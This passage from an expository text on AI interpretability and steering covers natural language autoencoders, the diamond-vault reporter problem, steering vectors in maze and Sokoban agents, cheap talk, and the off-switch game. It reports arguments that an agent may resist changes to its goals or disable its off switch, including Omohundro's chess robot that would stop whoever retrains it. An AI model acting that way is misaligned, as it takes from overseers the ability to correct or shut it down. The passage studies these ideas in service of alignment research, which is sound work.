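Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce false claims directly. (Mossing works at Anthropic and is one of the original NLA researchers.) They gave the verbaliser activations from several layers and from earlier in the text. For the last 50 steps of training, they also had Claude Opus 4.8 reward claims it could confirm from the text and penalise ones it could refute. This substantially improved accuracy with little harm to most other scores.

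They gave this reward only at the end of training because using it throughout made the NLA's false claims less frequent mainly by making it vague. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. An ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. An NLA given the reward throughout training mentioned only a likely university setting, which is less likely to be wrong but tells the reader much less.

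Their tests on the small model Qwen3-8B also show that a better reconstruction doesn't always make an NLA more useful. Every score improved during the first 100 steps of training, but over the next 400 the results diverged:

| What the NLA's text should reveal | After the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| A secret word that the model has learned to hide | Kept improving for most of training |
| A concept that researchers have injected into the activations | Kept improving for most of training |
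| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | No clear improvement |
| The age group of a blog's author | No clear improvement |
| The period in which a book was written | Declined |
| The method behind the answer to a maths problem | Declined |

The reconstruction reward kept rising while the last two scores fell. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some facts help auditors but help little with reconstruction, so other content gradually replaces them in a short text. Where scores stayed flat, the activation may not contain the answer. For example, whether a hint caused a mistake depends on what the model would have done without the hint, and a single activation may contain little information about that.

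The factuality reward also doesn't solve the hardest problem, which is verifying what an NLA writes about the model's inner state. The judge can't check these claims, so it is instructed neither to reward nor to penalize them. Training can therefore make an NLA more truthful about the text without making it more truthful about the model.

### A reporter that says what people would believe

Paul Christiano, who posed the Klingon problem, wrote *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. The report, for the Alignment Research Center, describes a general form of this difficulty. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show after each action it could take. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the system's internal states may represent the theft even though the people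 watching see nothing wrong.

The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, a model that reads the system's internal states and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can only train it on cases where they are confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on those cases:

| | People can tell what happened | A picture covers the camera and the diamond is gone |
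|---|---|---|
| A reporter that translates what the system represents | Right | "The diamond is gone" |
| A reporter that works out what a person would believe | Right | "The diamond is there" |

The training data cannot separate the two reporters, because whenever people know the truth, their beliefs match it. More examples of that kind wouldn't help, because the reporters disagree only in the cases people most need to ask about. The report describes various ways of favouring the translator, such as penalising unnecessary computation, and situations in which each could fail.

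An NLA isn't quite a reporter of this kind, because its main training doesn't use people's answers, but its warm start comes close. The verbaliser begins by imitating another language model's guesses, based on reading the text, about what the target is thinking. The reconstruction loss replaces these guesses with something better only if that improves the reconstruction. Denamganaï cites a study by Li and colleagues which found that tools of this type often report their own knowledge rather than that of the model they are reading. The factuality reward brings an NLA even closer to the diamond example, because it rewards only what a judge can confirm.

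One way forward is to test an NLA on knowledge that the model cannot state. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a writer's native language from an NLA's descriptions of its activations as it read an essay than from the essay itself. The activations must have held information that the model didn't use when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essay alone, so a sufficiently capable outside reader could have given the same answer. The NLA had also learned to write from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, another strong model. The result shows that an NLA can recover hidden information, but not that it would report what a system represents when every outside reader is mistaken.

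A cleaner test is to change the model's internal state and leave the text alone. The reporter's answer should change if it reads the state, and stay the same if it only works out what a reader would believe. The test with injected concepts is a simple version, and NLAs could often name concepts unrelated to the text. Denamganaï proposes doing the same with dispositions such as deceptiveness. Researchers would need another method to confirm that they had produced the intended state and that the altered activations were similar enough to those the NLA was trained on.

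### Networks that never learned words

All the networks that these researchers described in words were language models, and their method depends on this. A verbaliser copied from a language model already has English, and its later layers can already use the activations it has to describe. A copy of AlphaZero or of a fusion controller would also have layers that can use the activations, but it would have no language to describe them in.

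The verbaliser need not be an exact copy of the model it describes. Denamganaï mentions a system by Zhao and colleagues in which one shared decoder describes activations from several families of language models, with a small adapter for each model. Someone could try to attach an adapter to a fusion controller. But translating embeddings between language models and CLIP, which had learned partly from images, often worked poorly, and a controller has even less in common with a language model than CLIP does.

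The warm start would be another obstacle. For a language model, the researchers could ask Claude to summarise the text preceding each activation. A controller receives only measurements, so engineers would have to describe what was happening at each moment, perhaps that the plasma was drifting upwards or that a coil was near its limit. The verbaliser would then learn to write an engineer's interpretation of the situation. It could not describe distinctions that the controller uses but engineers don't, which are the kind people would most want it to reveal.

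It is also easier to copy a small network's activations into text without explaining them. Suppose one layer of a controller holds 200 numbers. The NLAs for Claude can write up to about 500 words or pieces of words for each activation, so a verbaliser with the same limit could write out each number to a digit or two. This would allow an excellent reconstruction but explain nothing. A much shorter limit would prevent this, as narrowing the channel did for Kottur and colleagues' networks, but it wouldn't ensure that the words kept their usual meanings.

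Probes and sparse autoencoders are probably a better place to start with such machines because, like the methods that found chess concepts in AlphaZero, they don't need the network to know any language. For a controller, engineers could train a probe on moments just before the plasma became unstable, or study the measurements that most strongly activate a direction in a sparse autoencoder. Because they would still choose the labels themselves, they would have to test each one by changing the activation in a simulator and checking whether the controller's commands to the coils change as the engineers would expect from the label.

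## Steering without a shared language

Engineers who test a label by changing an activation also change what the machine does. If they can predict the change, they can use the same edit to steer the machine. They can also steer it with training signals, such as rewards, or by rearranging its surroundings. None of these methods requires the machine to understand words or weigh an argument.

### Adding a direction to the activations

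A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour. They usually find one by contrast. They record the activations at one layer while the network behaves as they want and again while it doesn't, and then subtract one average from the other:

v = average of h<sup>+</sup> − average of h<sup>−</sup>

As the network runs, they replace each activation h at that layer with

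h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. Suppose the average activation is (4, 1) when a robot moves fast and (1, 2) when it moves slowly. Then v is (3, −1), and with α = 0.5 they add (1.5, −0.5) at every step. The weights don't change, so setting α to zero restores the original machine.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test on an agent without language, a network that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in a maze. The network received a small picture of the maze and chose a move. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

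One layer about halfway through the network holds 32,768 activations, arranged as 128 grids that correspond roughly to the maze. On 11 of the grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers set a single activation on one of these grids to +5.5, at a position with no cheese. The agent often went towards that position and ignored the real cheese.

The edit worked only partly. To measure it, the researchers calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each target square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 a move, an agent would have about a 3% chance of walking a ten-step path without deviating, though it could deviate and still arrive. Steering the agent to squares far from the route to the corner was harder.

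Mini and colleagues also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the corner worked only when added, so a steering vector doesn't always work in both directions.

Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. These edits therefore seem to have changed where the network located the cheese, not how strongly it pursued it.

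### Rewriting a plan

When an agent plans ahead, its plan is another place to intervene. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Other probes predicted which way the agent would push a box off it. Together, the predictions for all the squares showed the agent's route before the agent followed it. Each probe also provided a vector for each possible prediction, including "never", and the researchers could add these vectors to the agent's activations to change its plan.

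The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer route. To steer the agent onto the longer route, they added the "never" direction at squares on the short route and the direction for the longer route's first step. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

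| Layer edited | Agent takes the longer route | With random vectors | Agent pushes a box the longer way | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their results varied a lot. Disturbing the activations along the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The large gap between the two kinds of edit is still good evidence that the agent used the plan the probes had found.

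Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a similar network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found the plan in individual grids, so they didn't need probes. In 88% of 10,000 cases, editing the grids for the planned movements of the agent and boxes produced a different move that the researchers had chosen. Editing the grids for the next move worked about 99% of the time. Changing one move is an easier test than making the agent solve a whole level another way.

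The network extends its plan one square at a time, and based on their analysis, the researchers also multiplied the weights responsible for this by 1.4. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after the change it could solve a 40-by-40 level. To steer a machine this way, people need to understand part of how it works, but they don't need to share a language with it.

### When the contrast is zero

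Steering by contrast can fail even in a very simple case. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, trained a small network to cross a grid by either an upper or a lower route. The network took the upper route with probability 0.43. A steering vector made by contrasting the two routes only changed that probability to 0.41.

The network receives the same observation at the fork whichever way the agent then turns, so its activation h is the same in both sets of examples and the contrast is h − h = 0. Activations from later squares differ, but they reflect where the agent ended up, not what made it turn. The cheese vector avoided this problem because a maze with cheese looks different from one without.

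Poupart and colleagues instead calculated which small change to h would make each action more probable, and weighted it by a score for the behaviour that followed. In its simplest form, their vector is

v = average of G × ∇<sub>h</sub> log π(a | o)

where π(a | o) is the probability of action a after observation o, G is the score, and ∇<sub>h</sub> gives the direction in which changing h increases the logarithm fastest.

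Suppose only one direction w in the activation h affects the turn, and moving h along w makes the upper route more likely. If the probability of turning up is 0.43, the gradient is 0.57w for turning up and −0.43w for turning down. If the upper route scores +1 and the lower −1, the average of score times gradient is 0.43 × 0.57w + 0.57 × 0.43w, or about 0.49w. This average points toward the higher-scoring route even though h was the same for both turns.

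In the experiment, this raised the probability of the upper route to 0.82, compared with 0.86 for retraining the weights. A single demonstration of each route was enough. The researchers also made a separate vector for each of three chess tactics, using 40 puzzles per tactic, and the vectors still helped when all three were added at once. The method requires access to the weights, which are needed to calculate the gradient.

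### Robots

Much of the work on steering robots uses policies that accept instructions in words. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) presented what they called the first framework for steering these policies through internal directions, such as ones for speed. Words don't always control these robots well. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that four of the five policies they tested relied less on the instruction than on the camera images whenever the scene made the goal obvious.

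Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task and substituted them while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. The policy π0.5 followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. The figure was 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. On a real arm, the method produced the intended task in all 26 trials in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another.

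Despite the high figure, the recorded activations captured a movement tied to fixed coordinates rather than an idea such as "pick up the block". When the researchers moved the block 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed on empty air or on whatever block was there. A robot steered with this recording would make the correct motion but miss any object that had been moved.

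Edits that respond to the situation can do better. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, worked with a policy for small flying robots that uses no language. It had learned only to reach goals and avoid obstacles. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features of its activations, and trained a second network to adjust a few of them at each moment. If f is the strength of a feature, the second network chooses m and c and replaces f with

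mf + c

They report that this made the robots match a set speed, fly in formation and keep away from surveillance cameras. The original policy had never encountered cameras and had no input that detected them. The second network received information about the cameras and translated it into edits, so the policy could avoid them without having a concept of them. However, the second network also learned from rewards, and people can't talk to it either.

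In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a constant push to the model's activations made a robot arm move higher, as intended, but the arm often failed its task. When a controller varied the push, the arm completed about 74% of tasks while the researchers steered its height and 76% while they steered its speed.

Steering can also help a machine recover from failure. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), a robot that followed spoken or written directions succeeded in 37.2% of real-world trials on its own. When an operator saw it fail, the researchers added a vector that made it reason more often before acting, and the success rate rose to 74.4%. Some of the failed trials might also have succeeded on a second attempt without steering, and the method relied on a person noticing the failure.

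### From rabbit to mouse

People can edit an activation in English using a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the pair of models that turns an activation into text and back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, which had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's text for the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit.

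The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout that text, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into two activations. If Δ is the edited reconstruction minus the original one, they replaced the model's real activation h with

h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

so that the push had a length of α times that of h. Using the difference has an advantage, since anything the reconstructor misses in both versions should largely cancel out.

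The edit succeeded about half the time. Once α reached 0.5, "rabbit" disappeared. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but together they made up fewer than 80% of completions. Some of the rest were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Neither new word rhymes with "grab it", so the edit replaced the planned word without producing a good new plan for the couplet.

The result is evidence that the NLA's text captured something that affected what the model wrote next. It doesn't show that the rest of the text was true. It also doesn't rule out that a vector made from text full of the word "mouse" just makes that word more likely.

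A second experiment makes that explanation less plausible. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but the prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then edited the NLA's text, changing only the reward for even numbers to a penalty. The resulting vector increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector did. But the model's behaviour in this set-up depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

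People wrote these edits in English, but the edits still steered the model. Nobody gave the model a reason to treat even numbers as bad for it, and the claim took effect before the model could evaluate it.

### Reward, demonstration and correction

People who can't edit a machine's activations may still be able to teach it by rewarding it, showing it what to do or pushing its arm aside. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes all of these signals as choices. The machine assumes that the person could have done something else and always, or at least usually, picks the better option.

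To learn from a choice, the machine needs a list of the options and a rule that connects each option with a behaviour. The table gives some examples.

| What the person does | What the person could have done instead | What the machine should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two behaviours | Picked the other | The chosen behaviour is better |
| Demonstrates a task | Demonstrated it another way | No other way is better |
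| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it differently | The path through the new position is better than the paths other pushes would have produced |
| Punishes the machine | Rewarded it | It did worse than the person expected |
| Switches the machine off | Let it continue | Stopping is better than what it was about to do |
| Leaves a carpet untouched | Walked across it | The person wants to keep the carpet clean |

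Let r be a possible reward function, meaning a rule that scores behaviours by how much the person wants them. Let ψ(c) be the behaviour that goes with option c. The probability that the person chooses c* from a set of options C is then

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

where the sum runs over every option in C. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best. The machine then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about r.

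Suppose a machine considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, option A is worth 2 to the person and option B is worth 0. Under the second, the values are reversed. The person picks A. If β is 1, the probability of that choice is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second. Since the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the first now has a probability of 0.88.

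The same choice leads to other conclusions if the machine makes other assumptions:

| How the machine interprets the choice of A | Probability of the first hypothesis |
|---|---|
| The person usually picks the better option (β = 1) | 0.88 |
| The person is more reliable than that (β = 2) | 0.98 |
| The choice is noise (β = 0) | 0.50 |
| The person is pointing out the option to avoid (β = −1) | 0.12 |

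So these signals need a code too. A machine that treats the choice as noise learns nothing from it, and one that reads it backwards learns the opposite of what the person meant, like the receiver who confused the blue and yellow lamps. Mistakes about the options are just as damaging. If the person could not have chosen B, picking A revealed nothing about what they wanted, but a machine that treated B as available would still go to 0.88.

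Ordinary rewards are also easy to misread. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished according to their expectations. As a machine improves, its trainer may start to punish work that would have earned a reward a week earlier. A machine that took each reward as a fixed score would treat the same work as worse than before. Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine with the wrong model of a person could end up with worse aims than those a designer would have written by hand.

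The maze network was trained with an ambiguous signal, a reward that hardly distinguished "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner". In the formula, two hypotheses that score every available behaviour equally keep the same relative probabilities however many choices the machine observes. Placing the cheese in more parts of the maze during training would have helped far more than increasing the reward.

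A machine that treats people's choices as evidence of what they want comes closer to considering reasons than one in which training simply adjusts the weights. But a person's choice doesn't explain why the chosen option is better. Choices can also steer either kind of machine only while it is still learning, which rules out a controller with fixed weights.

### Moving the cheese

The remaining option is to leave the machine alone and change its surroundings, so that the same goal produces a different result. For example, a lamp beside a thermostat can make a heated room cooler without changing the setpoint. If the thermostat holds its sensor at 20 °C and the lamp warms the sensor by 3 °C, the rest of the room settles at about 17 °C.

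In the maze study, moving the real cheese directed the agent better than any of the edits to its activations did. The researchers took this as a sign that the network tracked the cheese in ways they hadn't found. Moving the cheese has a considerable advantage over editing activations because it affects everything the network uses to track the cheese, including the parts researchers haven't found.

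In about 5,000 mazes where the cheese and the corner lay in different directions, the agent reached the cheese 71% of the time. It was more likely to do so if the cheese was close to the point where the paths divided. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, so cheese just behind a wall could attract the agent even when the path to it was long. A person could use these patterns to steer the agent without looking inside the network.

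Changing a machine's surroundings can steer it only if the machine detects and responds to the change. The Sokoban agent could change its plan when walls appeared or disappeared, so a real wall might have the same effect as the "never" direction. The flying robots respond to obstacles, so someone could presumably redirect them by moving an obstacle. Putting up a camera would have no effect, because the original policy can't detect one.

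A machine may also fail to adjust to a change. One of Grant and colleagues' robots had learned to put a can of soup in a basket. When the researchers moved the basket five centimetres, the robot put the soup on the floor. It had worked well because the basket was always in the same place, so a person could not have redirected it by moving the basket.

The side effects can be much worse outside a laboratory. The lamp by the thermostat makes everyone in the room colder, and the old behaviour returns if someone switches it off. In "Autofac", the heap of tungsten worked because the factories needed the metal, but it also started a war. Mazes and Sokoban levels contain nobody who could be hurt, so good results there don't show that the method would be safe in a factory or a city. A person has to predict how the machine will respond and how the change will affect everyone else, without being able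 to ask the machine about its plans.

Makers who can't reach a deployed machine may still have a copy of it. If they have a realistic enough simulator, they could use the copy to test a change there before trying that change on the original. But if nobody can connect to the original or retrain it, changing its surroundings is the only method in the table that they can still use.

| Method | Weights | Live activations | Control of training | Surroundings |
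|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector found by contrast | No access needed | Read and change | Not needed | No change needed |
| Steering vector found from gradients | Read | Read and change | Not needed, but people must score examples | No change needed |
| Edit written through an NLA | Copy, to build the NLA | Read and change | Needed for the NLA, not for the machine | No change needed |
| Direct change to the weights | Read and change | Read, to find which weights matter | Not needed | No change needed |
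| Reward, demonstration or correction | Training changes them, or the machine updates its own estimates | No access needed | Needed, unless the machine still learns in use | No change needed |
| Changed surroundings | No access needed | No access needed | Not needed | Change something the machine detects and responds to |

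## When the machine understands and does not change course

Engineers can steer a machine even if it understands nothing they say. But a machine that understands a message perfectly may still carry on as before, because to be persuaded it must also believe the message, and the message must bear on something it is pursuing. O'Neill told the representative that the war was over but gave it no way to check this, and its shutdown rule didn't depend on the war anyway.

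### Why a machine might not believe people

In the signalling games described earlier, both players wanted the same outcome, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a sender can tell a receiver when their interests differ. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because sending a message doesn't in itself lower the sender's payoff, and the message commits nobody to anything and can't be checked.

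Suppose a person knows what cut in a factory machine's output would be right by the machine's own standards. Call this cut θ, and suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (no cut) to 1 (a complete stop). The machine's target is θ, while the person's is slightly larger, θ + b. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual cut and their target.

If b were 0.05 and the machine took every number literally, a person who knew that θ was 0.40 would report 0.45. A machine that understood her motives would subtract 0.05, so she would report 0.50 instead. Each correction would prompt a larger exaggeration, so no code that gives the exact number can last.

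Vaguer messages can last, because exaggerating then means jumping a long way. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of a graduate course at MIT, shows that in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning alone) the message reveals only which interval θ lies in. The machine then cuts its output by the midpoint of that interval. If θ falls exactly on a cut point θ<sub>n</sub> between two intervals, the person must be indifferent between the two messages, so the cut she wants lies halfway between the two midpoints:

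θ<sub>n</sub> + b = ½ × [(θ<sub>n−1</sub> + θ<sub>n</sub>)/2 + (θ<sub>n</sub> + θ<sub>n+1</sub>)/2]

This rearranges to

θ<sub>n+1</sub> − θ<sub>n</sub> = (θ<sub>n</sub> − θ<sub>n−1</sub>) + 4b

so each interval is 4b longer than the one before it. When b is 0.05, three intervals have lengths x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4, which add up to 1 if x is about 0.13. The cut points are then about 0.13 and 0.47. Four intervals won't fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2.

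At most three messages can therefore be credible, for example "small", "medium" and "large", and the machine responds with cuts of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. If the person knows that θ is 0.40, she wants a cut of 0.45. The 0.30 she gets by saying "medium" is closer to that than the 0.73 she would get by saying "large", so she honestly says "medium".

The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several values of b. The last column gives the machine's typical error, the square root of its average squared error.

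| Difference in preferred cuts (b) | Most messages that can be credible | Cut points | Machine's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.29 |

With two messages, the first interval has length ½ − 2b, which shrinks to zero when b reaches 0.25. The machine then learns nothing from the person's messages.

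A wider channel doesn't help. At b = 0.05, the person's choice among three messages conveys about 1.4 bits, and she could write the machine a thousand words without conveying more. Both sides lose by this, since in this version of the model both prefer more informative messages, but the person can't commit to reporting honestly. There is also always an equilibrium in which the machine ignores every message, so the person has no reason to send a meaningful one.

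O'Neill was in a worse position than this person, because he wanted the network to stop regardless of the facts. Wolitzky mentions that when a sender always wants the same one of two actions, no message is informative. O'Neill would have said the war was over even if it wasn't, so although he was telling the truth, a suspicious machine had no reason to believe him.

People can sometimes get around these limits, which depend on the model's assumptions. The most direct way is to offer evidence the machine can check, since the model covers only claims it can't. Another is to make comparisons. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good she sells, so the buyer can believe her when she says which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. Similarly, someone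 who wants a machine to close one of two plants, and doesn't mind which, could credibly say which plant matters less.

Asking a second person what they know can also help. The machine can act on the two reports when they match and do something both people dislike when they don't. Wolitzky warns that such a punishment may not be realistic, and it doesn't deter two people who can agree on a lie beforehand.

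The model applies only to a machine that thinks about people's motives. A fusion controller doesn't, and a language model may accept a claim simply because its training made it trusting. A trusting machine is easier for anyone to persuade, including people who are lying to it.

### Arguments and possible minds

A machine can believe every premise of an argument and still not act on the conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that for any argument, however convincing people find it, some possible mind would not accept it.

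One of his reasons is the number of possible minds. A trillion bits can specify about 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup> different minds, so a claim that they all respond to an argument in the same way has that many chances to be false.

His other reason is that any mind that accepts an argument is a physical system that enters a certain state after receiving it. Suppose a transistor in a machine puts out +3 volts when the machine agrees. Someone could build an almost identical machine with an extra part that switches the output to −3 volts at that moment. Nothing in the argument can prevent this. Whether an argument compels a mind depends on how the mind is built, and a machine has no separate inner judge that could read its program and overrule it.

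Yudkowsky applies this to factual beliefs as well as values. Two minds watch someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One puts the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7, and the other at 2/7. Both follow Bayes' rule, but they started with different assumptions about the barrel.

Yudkowsky's claim is hard to dispute as a claim about possible minds, but it has less bearing on the machines people actually build. People call a mathematical proof compelling even though it would not convince a pocket calculator, and a machine with a part that reverses its conclusions would be a strange thing to build. The counting argument gives every possible mind equal weight, whereas engineers build very few of them and choose which ones. A language model trained on human writing has learned from many human arguments, so it may well respond to many of the arguments that move people. The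 claim still rules out relying on an argument without knowing anything about the machine that will receive it.

A reader who believed in objective moral truths suggested giving an AI plenty of information about what people think is right and letting it work out who is correct. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied by asking what code would run while the AI made that judgment, and where the code would come from. The reader answered that if people already knew the code, the AI wouldn't be smarter than they are. That may be true, but if people can't describe a process, they also can't check it before relying on it.

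### Why an agent might protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is to protect their own goals, which is a reason to expect resistance even from machines that nobody deliberately built to be stubborn.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. When someone tries to change the robot so that it also values checkers, it resists because it would then play less chess. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 games of chess if left unchanged, and 500 games of chess and 500 of checkers if changed. It has to judge the change by its current goal, which counts only the loss of 500 chess wins. It may fully understand that the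 changed robot would be just as satisfied, but its current goal gives that no weight.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this goal-content integrity and restricts it to final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. An intelligent agent routinely changes its subgoals when it learns something new. The chess robot, on its way to a tournament, will turn round if someone shows it that the organisers have cancelled the event. People can therefore persuade such a machine quite easily about means, as long as the facts support their case and the machine believes them.

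Even final goals may change. Bostrom's exceptions include an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, and an agent that already wants to become, say, more compassionate. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro mentions a system that deletes part of its goals because storing them takes too many resources. He later added that a system may accept new goals if the alternative is worse by its present ones. If the chess robot thinks it has a 90% chance of being shut down unless it accepts checkers, refusing is worth an average of 100 games of chess and accepting 500, so it should accept. But the threat also gives the robot a reason to stop whoever is making it, and Omohundro expects a chess robot with no other values to do so.

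The argument assumes an agent that plans ahead, foresees what a change to its goals would do, and can act to prevent that change. The fusion controller meets none of these conditions, and its makers retrained it without resistance. It is less clear how well the argument fits language models, because nobody writes a list of goals into them and what they pursue can depend a lot on their instructions. Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their own final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. A machine with vague goals might likewise do little to prevent changes to them.

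### Whether reason includes moral reasons

Some philosophers would reply that the chess robot is clever but not fully rational. They think there are facts about what is right, and that anyone who fully understood these facts would be moved to act on them. If they are right, a fully rational machine would respond to a good moral argument whatever goal it started with.

Derek Parfit's example of a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference, which Bostrom quotes, makes this view more plausible. The man cares about pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although he knows the agony will hurt just as much when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this preference irrational. If he was right, an agent's goals can be irrational, as well as its way of pursuing them, and a robot that gives no weight to human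 suffering might be making a similar mistake.

Bostrom doesn't deny any of this. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and points out that the man in the example could have all of these skills. His orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it can have. Even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might be extremely good at planning yet lack whatever it takes to understand them.

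David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. That would support Bostrom's thesis, but Bostrom doesn't need it. Even if beliefs alone could motivate an agent, he argues, the agent could also have a desire strong enough to override them.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about the word "rational", and each side can be right in its own sense of the word. The remaining question is whether a machine could learn to predict and plan extremely well without also acquiring an understanding of moral reasons that would change what it does. Bostrom's thesis is only that such a machine is possible, so it doesn't establish how often training would produce one. The philosophers' view doesn't establish this either without some account of how a planning machine would come to grasp moral facts. People dealing with a particular machine can't safely assume that it would grasp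 them.

Even if the philosophers are right, a machine that responds to moral reasons may not do what people ask. It would stop when stopping is right, but its makers might want it to stop for some other reason, or be mistaken about what is right.

### The off-switch game

A more hopeful approach is to build a machine that has a reason to listen from the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that wants whatever is best for a particular human but isn't sure what that is. It is considering some action, and it can do one of three things:

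- go ahead without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch
- switch itself off
- tell the human what it plans and wait, so that she can either allow the action or switch the robot off

Suppose the action is worth either +4 or −6 to the human, with equal probability. She knows which, but the robot doesn't. Going ahead is worth ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = −1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human is reliable, she allows the action when it is worth +4 and stops it when it is worth −6. Waiting is then worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 on average, so the robot should wait.

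The human's decision carries information that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting for that decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but it would strike as often when the action was good as when it was bad, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to it.

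People make mistakes, and Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a general way to include them. If p is the probability that the action is good, G the average gain when it is good, L the average loss when it is bad, and e the chance that the human chooses wrongly, then

value of waiting = p(1 − e)G − (1 − p)eL

Their version also lets the human err more often in one case than in the other. In the example, if she errs 40% of the time, waiting is worth ½ × 0.6 × 4 − ½ × 0.4 × 6 = 0, which is no better than the machine switching itself off. The table adds a second action, worth +6 or −4 with equal probability, for which the danger is different.

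| What the robot does | Action worth +4 or −6 | Action worth +6 or −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead without asking | −1 | 1 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a human who never errs | 2 | 3 |
| Waits for a human who errs 20% of the time | 1 | 2 |
| Waits for a human who errs 40% of the time | 0 | 1 |
| Waits for a human who errs 50% of the time | −0.5 | 0.5 |

With the first action, a robot that expects the human to err more than 40% of the time switches itself off, which is probably harmless, but with the second it goes ahead without asking.

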